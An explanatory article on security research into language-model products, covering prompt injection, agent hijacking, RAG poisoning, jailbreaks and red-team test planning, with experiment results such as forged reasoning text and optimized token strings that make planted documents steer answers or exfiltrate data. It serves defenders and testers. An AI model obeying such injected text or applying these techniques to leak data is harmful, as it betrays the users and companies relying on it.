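# Security research on large language model vulnerabilities: methods, free tools and the readiness of defenders

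## What are security researchers looking for in systems built on language models?

A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that continues whatever text it receives. Companies now build these models into other software, such as search engines that summarise web pages, assistants that read and send email, tools that write and run code, and helpdesk bots that answer from a company's manuals. Security researchers studying these products mainly want to know who can supply text to the model and what that text can make the whole product do. Often an outsider can steer the product even though the code has no errors and every component works as intended, because the model acts on text that the outsider wrote.

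### One sequence of text

The simplest product of this kind is a translation service. The developer writes a line asking for a translation into French, the program pastes the customer's text underneath, and the model continues from there. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, used this example to show how developers were building software on OpenAI's GPT-3 by joining strings of text. Larger products join more pieces of text. The context, meaning all the text a model reads before it answers, typically contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the conversation so far, and any web pages, emails or files that the software has fetched.

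Before text reaches the model, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and swaps each token for a number. The model then calculates which token is likely to come next. Some developers put quotation marks or rows of dashes around text they do not trust. Willison (2025) explains in *Prompt injection*, a collected series of posts, that this helps little because the marks become a few more numbers in the same list, and an attacker can write text that gets around them.

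Role tags give developers a stronger kind of label. These special markers divide the context into system instructions, user messages, the model's own reasoning, its answers, and results from tools. Training is supposed to make the model rank system text above user text and treat tool results as information, not commands. Outsiders cannot normally insert genuine tags. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the tags work by examining models' internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from that activity. Because the wording never changed, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags themselves. They then took 200 real conversations and put the users' words inside tool tags. If the tags determined how the model read the text,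 the probe would have classified those words as tool output. Across four models, it instead gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88% and "tool" never more than 20%, so text that sounded like a user's was represented as user text despite its tool tags.

The same confusion was correlated with successful attacks. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get a model to upload a secret file, keeping the hostile command fixed and varying the words around it. The success rate rose from 2% when the probe measured the command as least like user text to 70% when it measured it as most like user text. The wording could have affected success for other reasons, but another of their experiments gives stronger evidence of cause. They forged text in the style of a model's own reasoning, and success fell from 61% to 10% when the text was rewritten to keep the argument but remove the style.

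The probes ran on models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may behave differently. The tested models also had some defences. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain command in a web page, it succeeded 0 to 2% of the time against all but one model, where it succeeded 26% of the time. They think the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks but not to recognise where text comes from. Adding forged reasoning to the same command raised the success rate to between 56 and 70%, which fits that explanation well.

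### From a translation trick to a class of attack

Prompt injection is any text in a model's context that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's. The company Preamble reported the problem privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 under the name "command injection", according to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026). The public learned of it that September, when the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was given a passage to translate and instead followed an order in the passage to output something else. GPT-3 did this even when the developer's instructions warned that the passage might contain a trick. Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed the name "prompt injection" a day later, on 12 September.

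Goodside's example is direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the text into the product. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) studied indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile text arrives inside content that the system reads for an innocent user. They demonstrated the attack against Microsoft's Bing chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications, and classified the ways to deliver it. An attacker can plant text on a page that a search will retrieve, email it to the victim, hide it in an image, or put it in a snippet that people copy and paste. Bing's chat assistant could read whatever page was open in the browser, and text hidden from human visitors on that page was enough to change the assistant's behaviour.

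NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by what the attacker must control. Direct injection requires only the ability to send the system a query. Indirect injection requires control over a resource the system will read, and the person harmed is often the system's main user. Researchers have also turned toward indirect injection. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 37 papers on attacks up to October 2025, 20 on indirect injection and 17 on direct. In 30 of the 37, the attacks aimed to make the system do something other than its task. Only four papers covered attacks on confidential data and two covered attempts to make the system unusable, though attempts to steal data increasingly rely on taking over the system's actions as well.

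### Document stores and agents

Many products answer questions from a private collection of documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, software searches the collection for passages that match the question and adds the best matches to the model's context. RAG poisoning means planting documents in that collection so that the search returns them and they change the answer or the system's behaviour. If a planted document contains instructions, the attack is a form of indirect prompt injection. But the document may contain only a false statement, which the model repeats while following its developer's instructions. A filter that looks for hidden commands would not detect it. RAG poisoning is easy to confuse with training-data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the text a model learns from. RAG poisoning leaves the model unchanged and takes effect as soon as the search returns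 the document.

Prompt injection can happen by accident. In June 2024 Willison described a demonstration chatbot that answered questions from the documentation of a software tool he had written. When asked about the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil. The documentation had nothing on the meaning of life, but a search that ranks passages by similarity always returns something, and the nearest match was a release note containing a sample prompt that asked a model to play a gerbil. The model followed the sample prompt as if it were a request.

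An agent is a model connected to tools that let it act, for example by browsing, running code or sending messages. The term has no settled definition, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In the usual cycle, as Wang and colleagues describe it, the model reads its context and writes a tool call, and the surrounding software executes the call and adds the result to the context for the next round. Each round can therefore bring in more outside text, which can influence what the agent does through later tool calls.

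Agent hijacking is the use of prompt injection to make an agent take actions that serve the attacker. CAISI, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives the examples of sending out the user's sensitive data and downloading and running malicious code. CAISI uses "agent hijacking" and "indirect prompt injection" to mean the same thing, but the terms are worth separating because injection is the means and hijacking is the result. If a summarising tool can't take actions, a successful injection may only produce a bad summary. An agent's own user may also try to misuse its tools by typing instructions to it directly, which NIST lists among the direct attacks.

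In security engineering, a trust boundary is a point where content or commands pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted component. An agent has many of them. Wang and colleagues class the developer's and user's prompts as trusted and tool results as untrusted. They place retrieved documents in between, because most researchers assume these are safe but some do not. All of these share one context, with no isolation of privileges between them. Much of a researcher's work is finding where outside text enters that context and tracing what it can reach from there.

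### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, a flaw that web developers have known about for nearly thirty years. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written program builds a query by pasting whatever a visitor typed into a form between two quotation marks. A visitor who types a closing quotation mark followed by a command can make the database run that command. Text that was meant to be data becomes an instruction, as in the translation service. NIST still described the two flaws as similar in 2025.

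Prompt injection lacks the fix that works for SQL injection. A program can send the database a parameterised query, in which the command contains a placeholder and the visitor's text travels separately. The database treats that text as a value whatever it contains, so nothing a visitor types can become a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for a language model that would separate instructions from input in the same way. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered one with a field for each, and that injection through the input field still worked. Within days Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, admitted to knowing how to beat SQL injection but having no reliable solution for prompt injection. An April 2023 update to the original post called parameterised prompts "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture.

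The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) came to a similar view. It had once suggested that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025 David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison was dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix. A database engine already treats instructions and data differently, and a parameterised query enforces that difference. A language model only predicts the next token and makes no such distinction, so defenders try to add one by training the model to favour instructions, marking some text as data, and scanning for attacks.

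David C wants developers to think of the model as a confused deputy instead, a component with privileges that somebody without them tricks into acting on their behalf. In his view, engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so it is sensible to limit the damage it can do when confused.

The argument is hard to dispute as a claim about how models are built. Training does give models some tendency to resist orders from the wrong source, as the failure of plain injected commands in the experiments by Ye and colleagues suggests, but this is a much weaker protection than a parameterised query. Developers also can't simply screen out dangerous phrases, because no single character or phrase identifies an attack. Course notes from Loyola Marymount University list ways to give the same order, including other languages, paraphrases and simple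 encodings. David C also worries about timing, because SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases but before most had dealt with the flaw, and companies are now building language models into most of their applications.

An auditor who finds parameterised queries wherever a program takes outside input can call those queries safe from SQL injection. No similar inspection can show that an email assistant built on a language model is safe, and an attack that fails nine times may work on the tenth. Researchers therefore report the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attack attempts that an evaluator judges to have succeeded. The evaluator may be a fixed rule, another model or a person.

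### Jailbreaks, harmful content and bug-hunting

Much model testing instead tries to find out what a model will tell people. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get a model to break its own content rules, for instance by explaining how to make a drug. The user is the attacker here, whereas in an indirect injection the user is usually the victim. In March 2024, Willison distinguished jailbreaking from prompt injection by saying that an attack is prompt injection only if a developer has combined trusted text with untrusted text.

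Many security catalogues draw the line between jailbreaking and prompt injection differently. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software risks, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. This makes some sense because both attacks work through crafted input, and they overlap in practice. Chat products often keep some of their content rules in the system prompt, so a user who overrides those rules has carried out both attacks at once.

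The distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection matters most to someone buying protection. Willison imagines a vendor's filter, trained on jailbreaks, that might well stop a user from getting a napalm recipe out of a model but let through an email asking an assistant to forward the latest sales figures to an outside address. Nothing in that email is offensive, and the mailbox's owner might make the same request. It is an attack only because of who wrote it and what the assistant can access. Testers can use a standard list of forbidden requests to learn something about how a model handles harmful content, wherever it runs. To test for prompt injection, they have to examine the application, because the same model may be harmless in a translation service and dangerous with access to a mailbox.

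Using AI to find bugs in ordinary code is different again, but the overlapping vocabulary can cause confusion. *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* (Willison, 2026) describes one such case. In June 2026 a US government directive led Anthropic to temporarily disable its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over what the company understood to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report behind the directive. Researchers had given the models source code containing known and deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to fix the code. With further manual work, they turned the output into scripts that test the patches. Moussouris considered this normal defensive work. Whether the rewording counts as a jailbreak is debatable, but it was not prompt injection, because the flaws were in the code under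 review and the instructions came from the people using the model.

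## How does a researcher plan and run a test?

Researchers test language model products in much the same way as other software. They agree on what they may attack, map the system, work out how an attacker could use outside text to cause harm, and then try it. The main difference is that they have to repeat each attack and measure its success rate, because a model's responses vary. Security teams call this work red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, but with permission.

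To illustrate the steps, suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that reads incoming mail, searches company files and can send messages from the employee's account. It also keeps notes on each employee's preferences between sessions. An employee might ask it to summarise the morning's mail, or to find last quarter's sales figures and send them to a colleague. The company wrote the software but rents the model from an outside provider.

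### Scope and permission

The tester and the system's owner first agree in writing which systems, accounts and actions the test may involve. According to OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), they should also agree on what the testers log, how they report, what happens to the data they collect, and how the company's security staff will tell the test from a real attack. For the mail assistant, the company can permit attacks on its own software, but not on the model provider's servers or a customer's mailbox. Because the assistant could send messages to real customers during a test, the tester uses test accounts, invented files and an outside mailbox that the tester controls.

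OWASP recommends starting with applications that handle sensitive data or guide high-stakes actions, and asking what each application can do. It also advises legal, risk and security staff to agree on thresholds and escalation rules before the test. Our fictional company might decide that sending any restricted file to an outsider is unacceptable, but that the security test can ignore a clumsy summary because it is a quality problem.

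The agreement also settles how much the tester will know. In a black-box test, the tester sees only what an outsider sees. A grey-box tester gets some inside information, and an assumed-breach test begins with the attacker already past the first defence. OWASP thinks grey-box and assumed-breach tests may be more useful for systems deeply embedded in a company's work. An assumed-breach test of the mail assistant could start with a hostile email already in the inbox, so the tester doesn't have to get it past the spam filter first.

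### Mapping the system

The tester next lists the model and its version, the system prompt, the data sources, the tools, the stored memory and the permissions. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a chapter of its online AI Exchange, adds to this list every channel through which outside content can arrive, including tool results and messages from other agents. For each item, the tester asks who can write to it and whose authority the software uses when it acts.

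Researchers can easily overlook whose permissions the system uses. If the mail assistant searches files with the employee's own rights, the employee can find only files they could already open. If it uses a single powerful account for everyone, a junior employee may be able to get the payroll by asking for it, without any prompt injection. OWASP's red teaming guide cites a set of exploits against Microsoft Copilot presented at Black Hat USA in 2024. Most took advantage of weak search permissions rather than flaws in the model.

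Design documents can be wrong, so the tester also watches the system do ordinary work. For example, if the assistant should ask for approval before writing to anyone outside the company, the tester tells it to send a harmless message to an outside address and checks that it asks first. OWASP recommends this kind of baseline because without it, the tester can't tell whether a control failed under attack or never worked.

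### What the attacker can write and see

A threat model describes who might attack, what they want and what they can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), provides a vocabulary for this by sorting attackers according to what they control. An attacker with query access, such as an employee at the keyboard, can attempt direct injection. One who controls a resource, such as a stranger who emails the company, can attempt indirect injection. An attacker may also be able to tamper with training data or modify the model itself. If the company does no training of its own, the tester can record the training data and the model as the provider's responsibility and leave them out.

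Vassilev and colleagues also sort attacks by their aim, and all four of their categories apply to the mail assistant:

- In an availability attack, a hostile email stops the assistant from using its file search.
- In an integrity attack, it produces a false summary.
- In a privacy attack, it forwards confidential mail to the attacker.
- In misuse, an employee gets the assistant to produce something its owner has forbidden.

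The test also depends on what the attacker can see. If the assistant replies to strangers automatically, an attacker can read each reply and adjust the next email. Without replies, the attacker has to guess, although a company insider might know the system prompt and the names of the tools. A tester who uses inside knowledge should say so in the report, because an attack that depends on knowing a tool's exact name is weaker evidence of what a stranger could do than of what an employee could do.

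The tester then marks the trust boundaries on the map. Mail and passages from the file search cross one when they enter the model's context. The model's output crosses another when it becomes a command to the sending tool, a note in stored memory, or a formatted answer on the employee's screen. The tester looks for paths from anything an attacker can write to a harmful action or a leak.

One such path begins when an outsider sends an email. When the employee asks for a summary, the email's text enters the model's context. The model then writes a search request, which brings passages from a confidential file into the context. Finally, the model writes a request to send a message, and the software sends it. The company could break this chain at several points, and the tester can examine each separately. The table lists the mail assistant's main paths.

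| Entry point | Who controls it | Possible action or leak | Test case and sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of an email | Anyone with the address | Sends a confidential file to an outsider | An employee account asks for a summary of the inbox. The outside test mailbox receives the invented file. |
| Attachment | Anyone with the address | Searches files that the task does not need | The employee asks about the attachment. The log shows an unrelated search. |
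| Shared company file | Any employee with write access | Gives a false answer or sends an unwanted message | The employee asks a question that the planted file matches. The false figure appears, or a message leaves. |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose email the assistant reads | Changes its behaviour in later sessions | The assistant reads the email, and the tester opens a new session. The planted preference is still there. |
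| Formatted answer | Anyone whose text reaches the context | Leaks data when the mail program loads an image | The employee opens the answer. The tester's web server receives an invented secret. |
| File search service | An employee with few rights | Returns restricted passages | The tester queries the service directly from a low-level account. A restricted passage comes back. |
| Sending tool | Whoever can steer the model's output | Sends mail without approval | The tester calls the tool directly with an outside recipient. The message leaves. |

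### Running each test

OWASP's AI Exchange gives a procedure for testing prompt injection. The tester collects known attacks from a public repository or a testing tool, drops any whose success the owner would accept, and adapts the rest to the product. In OWASP's example, quoting a price could be a serious failure for a car dealership's chatbot, though it would be harmless elsewhere. For the mail assistant, the tester would aim the attacks at the files and the sending tool, because a generic list of forbidden questions would test neither.

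The researcher needs a way to tell whether each attack has succeeded. To detect a leak, the researcher can put a unique string in the invented files and search the outside mailbox for it. OWASP considers checks on downstream effects generally more effective than scanning the model's answer. For example, an assistant can tell the employee that it only summarised the mail when it also sent a file. A misleading summary can't be detected by searching for a fixed string, so a person or another model has to judge it.

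The attack should also arrive the same way a real one would. The tester sends a real email from an outside account to the test inbox, so that it passes through the same filters and formatting as other mail. Pasting the same words into the assistant's chat box would skip the mail filter and present the text as the employee's own request, so the result might not show whether the attack would work by email. OWASP also tells testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live product.

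Some controls are better tested without the model. OWASP advises sending hand-made requests straight to the layer that checks tool calls, as in the last row of the table. If only a sentence in the system prompt prevents mail to outside addresses, the direct request will go through, and the tester will have found a missing control without writing an injection. The file search should also be tested directly. If it returns passages the employee is not allowed to see, OWASP counts that as a failure even when the model does not repeat them, because the data has already crossed the trust boundary.

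Long conversations need separate tests because a model that refuses a request in the first exchange may comply by the tenth, after a series of small steps. Testers also try rewordings, encodings and changes of format to see whether a filter recognizes only one version of an attack. OWASP gives limited credit to a system that resists some of these variations, since free tools produce them easily. Such resistance may deter a casual user, but it is not enough to protect a company's files from a determined attacker.

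### How many attempts are enough?

OWASP asks testers to run each test several times and report a success rate instead of a single pass or fail, but it leaves the number of runs to them. A tester who does too few runs can miss an attack that works only some of the time. If an attack works with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that works 10% of the time therefore has a 27% chance of showing up in three attempts, 65% in ten and 96% in thirty.

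Suppose the hostile email gets the mail assistant to send the invented file in 6 of 50 runs. The measured rate is 12%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 24%. The report should give the numbers of successes and runs as well as the percentage. The tester also has to clear the assistant's memory and restore the inbox before each run, because a note left over from run 3 could cause a success in run 4.

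A low success rate can still be serious. An attacker who sends 100 emails, each with an independent 2% chance of working, has an 87% chance of at least one success if nobody intervenes. OWASP also warns against dismissing rare outcomes that have a high impact.

### Showing the impact and testing the fix

The people who decide whether to fix a flaw often do not work on language models, so the tester has to show them what an attacker gains. To describe the security failure, the tester would report that an outsider with no account received a file marked confidential after an employee asked for a summary, not only that the assistant followed an instruction in an email. The evidence would include the steps to repeat the attack, the success rate, the log of tool calls and the copy of the file that reached the outside mailbox. An invented file is enough to prove the flaw, so the tester does not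 need to go on to real ones.

To rank findings from agents, OWASP looks at how much the agent can do on its own and whether the effect lasts beyond the session, can spread to other agents, and can be undone. The leaked file ranks as more serious on the last point because nobody can recall it. OWASP lets testers take alerts into account if the company can respond in time. An alert would help if the software held outgoing mail for review, but very little if the message left within a second.

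After a fix, the tester repeats the original attack, tries variations of it and checks that ordinary work still succeeds. The kind of fix affects how much a retest can prove. If the company only rewords the system prompt and the attack then fails 50 times out of 50, the true success rate could still be nearly 6%. If the software now blocks messages to outsiders unless the employee approves them, the tester can check that rule directly, as with any other code. But employees who see the approval request forty times a day may stop reading it, and OWASP suggests testing whether false urgency or repetition gets a harmful action approved.

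Vassilev and colleagues warn that new defences often look very strong but fail quickly against attacks their designers had not foreseen. They want people who propose a defence to try to break it too. OWASP recommends rerunning tests regularly, at least before each deployment, and reconsidering the choice of attacks each time. The mail assistant would need retesting whenever the provider changes the model, even if the company had not changed its own software.

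### What the frameworks contribute

OWASP's red teaming guide is most useful at the planning stage, and no published framework covers the whole process equally well. The guide divides an assessment into four phases, covering the model, its safeguards, the wider system, and the system's behaviour in use with people and other agents. For threat modelling, it borrows four questions from the *Threat Modeling Manifesto*: what is the team working on, what can go wrong, what will the team do about it, and did it do a good enough job?

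OWASP's separate AI Testing Guide is closer to a test plan. Its first version came out in November 2025 and covers the application, model, data and infrastructure layers, according to Srivastava in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. Its test cases are numbered, so two teams can refer to the same one. For example, the training company Practical DevSecOps advises running AITG-APP-01, the prompt injection case, before release.

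The OWASP Top 10 lists, one for language model applications and one for agentic applications, are shorter and name common kinds of risk. A tester can use them to check a plan for gaps and to label findings in terms that other security staff will recognise. They don't cover the details of a test, such as which mailbox to use or how many times to run an attack.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, groups the techniques in its ATLAS catalogue under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as gaining access or stealing data. The July 2026 release of *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics. It separates direct and indirect prompt injection from a "triggered" kind, in which an event or a user's action sets off the attack, and it lists incoming email among the events that can activate an agent. This matters to the mail assistant's tester because, if the assistant processes new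 mail by itself, the attack doesn't need an employee to ask for a summary, and nobody may be watching when it happens.

ATLAS also records how much evidence exists for each technique. In MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the lowest level, "Feasible", means a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" and "Realized" mark stronger evidence. In the July 2026 release, direct injection is rated "Realized", while indirect injection, RAG poisoning and the abuse of an agent's tools are rated "Demonstrated". A tester can use these levels to decide what to try first, but they do not measure how exposed a particular product is.

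*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly and that one project with industry helped revise it and add more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. The project also produced early playbooks for imitating attacks, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots. Separately, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on the autonomous agent OpenClaw to ATLAS techniques and looked for chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one may close several attack paths at once.

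The frameworks overlap heavily, as the hostile email shows. In NIST's terms it is a privacy attack by someone who controls a resource. In ATLAS it is an indirect or triggered injection followed by tool abuse and data theft. It would fall under the prompt injection case in the AI Testing Guide and under a risk category in a Top 10 list. A report that counted these four descriptions as separate findings would exaggerate what the tester had found. A small team could reasonably plan with OWASP's material, search ATLAS for attack paths it has missed, and use NIST's terms to describe what the attacker controls.

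### How a bug hunter does it

Bug bounty hunters look for flaws in companies' products in return for payment, and they usually start without knowing how the product works. Joseph Thacker, a full-time hunter and former AI engineer, set out a method in a 2025 guide to hacking AI applications. He first tries to get the product to reveal its system prompt, which often shows what the product can do. He then finds out which outside data the product reads and whether an ordinary user can change any of it.

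Thacker next looks for ways to send private data out of the product. He first checks whether the product displays images from outside addresses, because a request for an image can carry the data to the attacker's server without a click from the victim. A link can do the same if the victim clicks it, and a tool that sends email can also carry data out. Thacker then looks for familiar web flaws that a model may expose, such as access to another user's records or a script that runs in someone else's browser, and for flaws specific to AI products.

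Applied to the mail assistant, this method would lead quickly to the first and fifth rows of the table. It is efficient because an attacker cannot use stolen data without a way to get it out. Thacker weighs how likely untrusted text is to enter a system against how much harm it could do there. For example, to attack a product that reads server logs and opens internal support tickets, an attacker would have to cause an error containing the hostile text. This is unlikely, but an attacker who succeeded would be able to create tickets inside the company.

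How a researcher tests also depends on who pays for the work. Thacker warns that companies dismiss many AI vulnerability reports because the impact is unclear, and that most bounty programmes don't accept jailbreaks unless they specifically ask for them. Bounty hunters therefore need a clear demonstration, with screenshots and video in case the model behaves differently when the company tries it. They also need to know whether the model's provider or the application's developer is responsible for the fix. A hunter is paid for finding one attack path that works and has no duty to examine the rest, but the company's own tester has to report which paths were tested and which were not. OWASP's AI Exchange counts an untested area as a finding.

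### Is there an agreed standard yet?

Feffer and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, criticised red teaming for lacking agreed scope and standards. Rawat (2024), in *Attack Atlas*, similarly complained that practitioners had little guidance suited to real systems. OWASP's first red teaming guide, published in January 2025, only partly met these objections. It described its contents as "a concise list of techniques rather than fully fleshed-out methodologies".

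The complaint about guidance is much less valid now that testers can follow the AI Exchange's step-by-step procedures and the AI Testing Guide's numbered test cases. OWASP also has an AI Security Verification Standard, a catalogue of requirements that auditors can test. A competent security tester who had never worked on a language model could use this material to plan a respectable test of the mail assistant.

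There has been less progress in agreeing on scope. OWASP's red teaming guide covers bias, toxic language and false statements as well as security, and it advises everyone involved to agree on the scope of each project to avoid misunderstanding. The AI Exchange, also from OWASP, concentrates on security and leaves conventional penetration testing to other resources. A company that buys "AI red teaming" could get either kind of test, so it has to check the scope.

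The standards are also young. The AI Testing Guide still had "incubator" status on OWASP's website in 2026. The project behind OWASP's red teaming guide lists material from the second quarter of 2026 on its page, *Red Teaming & Evaluation*, but still says there that it "will provide a standardized methodology". Vassilev and colleagues found a similar problem in research, where papers on defences routinely report results that nobody can compare, for lack of reliable benchmarks.

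Some of this variation is reasonable. A hospital and a games company may accept different risks, and OWASP's procedure makes the verdict depend on how severe and how likely the harm is in each setting. But the procedure leaves the choice of attacks and the number of runs to the tester. Two firms could follow it faithfully on the same mail assistant and reach opposite verdicts because one ran each attack 5 times and the other ran it 500 times.

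## How do researchers test whether planted documents can steer a system's answers?

One test in the mail assistant's plan is to plant a false figure in a shared company file and ask a question that matches the file. If the answer is correct, the researcher still doesn't know why the attack failed. The search may not have retrieved the file, or the model may have received it but not used the false figure. Researchers measure retrieval and use separately because failures at each step have different causes and fixes.

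### How the search chooses documents

Before anyone asks a question, the software cuts the stored documents into passages, or chunks, and uses an embedding model to turn each one into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the software turns it into a vector too and scores each passage by how closely its vector matches the question's. It then puts the *k* highest-scoring passages into the language model's context along with the question. Many experiments use *k* = 5.

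A common score is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a question about last quarter's sales has the vector (3, 4). A sales report at (4, 3) scores (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and a holiday policy at (4, −3) scores 0. If the software takes only the best match, a planted file has to score above 0.96 to replace the sales report. If it takes the best five, the file only has to beat the fifth-best passage. The score doesn't depend on who wrote a passage or whether it is true.

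Some systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the question with each shortlisted passage and reorders the shortlist. It is better than comparing vectors at judging whether a passage answers the question.

### Two conditions for success

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) set out two conditions that a planted text must meet. The retrieval condition is that the search places the text among the top *k* passages. The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's chosen answer after reading it. These conditions can conflict, because an exact copy of the question would score very well in the search but contain no answer for the model to repeat.

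A single planted document can act only if the search returns it, so its chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(effect given retrieval)

In *AdversarialCoT*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted one document for each of 100 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries. The search returned the planted document for 91% of the questions, and the model Qwen3 then gave the attacker's answer in 78% of those cases. The product of these rates is the overall success rate, 71%. With first drafts of the same documents, the two rates were 76% and 52.6%, and the overall success rate was 40%. Revision therefore raised both rates, the second more than the first.

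Attacks with the same overall success rate can pose very different risks. If an attack succeeds 20% of the time because the search rarely finds the planted document, better wording might make it succeed almost always. If the search always finds the document but the model usually ignores it, a change of model could remove the protection. A tester can measure how often the model follows the document by putting it straight into the context. The tester also needs a run without the document, since a system that gives the wrong answer anyway has not been steered.

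### The PoisonedRAG experiment

Zou and colleagues ran the original experiment on three public question sets, with document stores of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts. They chose 100 questions from each set, picked a wrong answer for each question and planted five short passages supporting it. Each passage began with the question itself, so that the search would retrieve it, and continued with a false account written by GPT-4 to lead the model to the wrong answer. With Google's PaLM 2 answering, the attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions, respectively. It also succeeded on 94 to 100% of questions against a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

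To show that both conditions matter, the researchers compared this attack with others that met only one of them or met both imperfectly. The table gives the results for Natural Questions, a set of questions answered from Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Share of the five retrieved passages that were planted | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Meaningless text tuned to match the question | 99% | 1% |
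| Text tuned to control the model, ignoring the search | 0% | 2% |
| An instruction naming the question and the wrong answer | 73% | 62% |
| The false account alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question followed by the false account | 96% | 97% |

The 97% figure comes from a test that unusually favoured the attacker. There were five planted passages and the search returned only five, so the model often saw nothing but planted text. When Zou and colleagues let the search return more passages, the success rate fell. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objects that the attack works only when planted passages outnumber correct ones among those retrieved. Later researchers have therefore concentrated on single-document attacks, which are harder to carry out but more plausible in practice.

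### False facts and hidden commands

Planted falsehoods and planted instructions need different tests. To test a falsehood, the researcher needs a question with a known answer and an evaluator that can recognise the wrong one. Zou and colleagues checked whether the text of each reply contained the attacker's answer. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, this text matching gave a success rate of 97%, while human readers counted 92%. A planted instruction can ask for something unrelated to the question, such as sending a message, and the tester can check whether the system sent it.

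Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested four prompt injection defences on text meant for an agent's memory. The best detector caught 84% of attacks with visible signs such as explicit commands, but only 43% of those written as ordinary facts or records of past work.

Models trained to reason step by step also seem to resist planted instructions better than planted falsehoods. In tests by Song and colleagues, a planted command to ignore the other documents succeeded 65% of the time against an ordinary seven-billion-parameter model and 32% against a reasoning model of the same size. The success rate of the PoisonedRAG method, using one false passage, fell only from 58% to 51%.

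The difference was larger in an experiment on deep research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports. In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 3,520 trials in an offline copy of such a system. Prompt injection had almost no effect. The researchers then planted pages that contained no instructions but introduced an invented measure for comparing products. The agents used the measure, and the attacker's product became the top recommendation in 16 to 28% of reports.

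### Will the search return a planted command?

Many studies of indirect prompt injection have skipped the step in which the system searches for relevant documents. Their users ask about "the latest email", which happens to be the hostile one, or the store contains only the hostile document. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested this step on 11 public collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 ordinary questions per collection, the researchers planted one document containing an instruction to answer "Yes" to everything. The search never ranked a planted document in its top five results.

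We would expect this from the arithmetic, since a command to say "Yes" has little in common with a question about medicine or finance. Copying the question into the document helped on some collections, but on ArguAna, a collection of debating arguments, the search still returned the document only about 20% of the time.

Chang and colleagues then added a short string of tokens solely to raise the similarity score. To find it, a program generated thousands of random strings, scored each one with the command, kept the best fifth and made their tokens more likely in the next round. Over 30 rounds, it made up to 150,000 requests to the embedding model, at a cost of about $0.21 per question on OpenAI's service. The attacker did not need to see the stored documents or the inside of any model.

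With strings of five to ten tokens, the search returned the planted document almost every time on seven of the collections. On the two hardest, it took about 15 tokens for the search to return the document typically more than 80% of the time. The attack was harder when the genuine documents closely matched the question. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine passage had an average similarity of 0.75 where the attack succeeded and as much as 0.82 where it failed. The size of the collection made no visible difference. A company with many good documents about its sales is therefore harder to attack on that subject than one with a huge archive that barely mentions sales.

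They next tested the whole chain on 11 language models of up to 32 billion parameters. In many cases, one planted document made the model answer "Yes" nearly every time. They also planted a hostile email in a real employee's mail from the Enron archive and asked agents ten common questions about the mailbox, repeating the tests five times. In a system of several agents running GPT-4o, the email led to the theft of login keys in 80% of trials. A single GPT-4o agent ran the hostile code in only 2%, although the search returned the email every time. Chang and colleagues suspect that the agent running the code in the larger system never saw the original email and trusted the code because it came from another agent.

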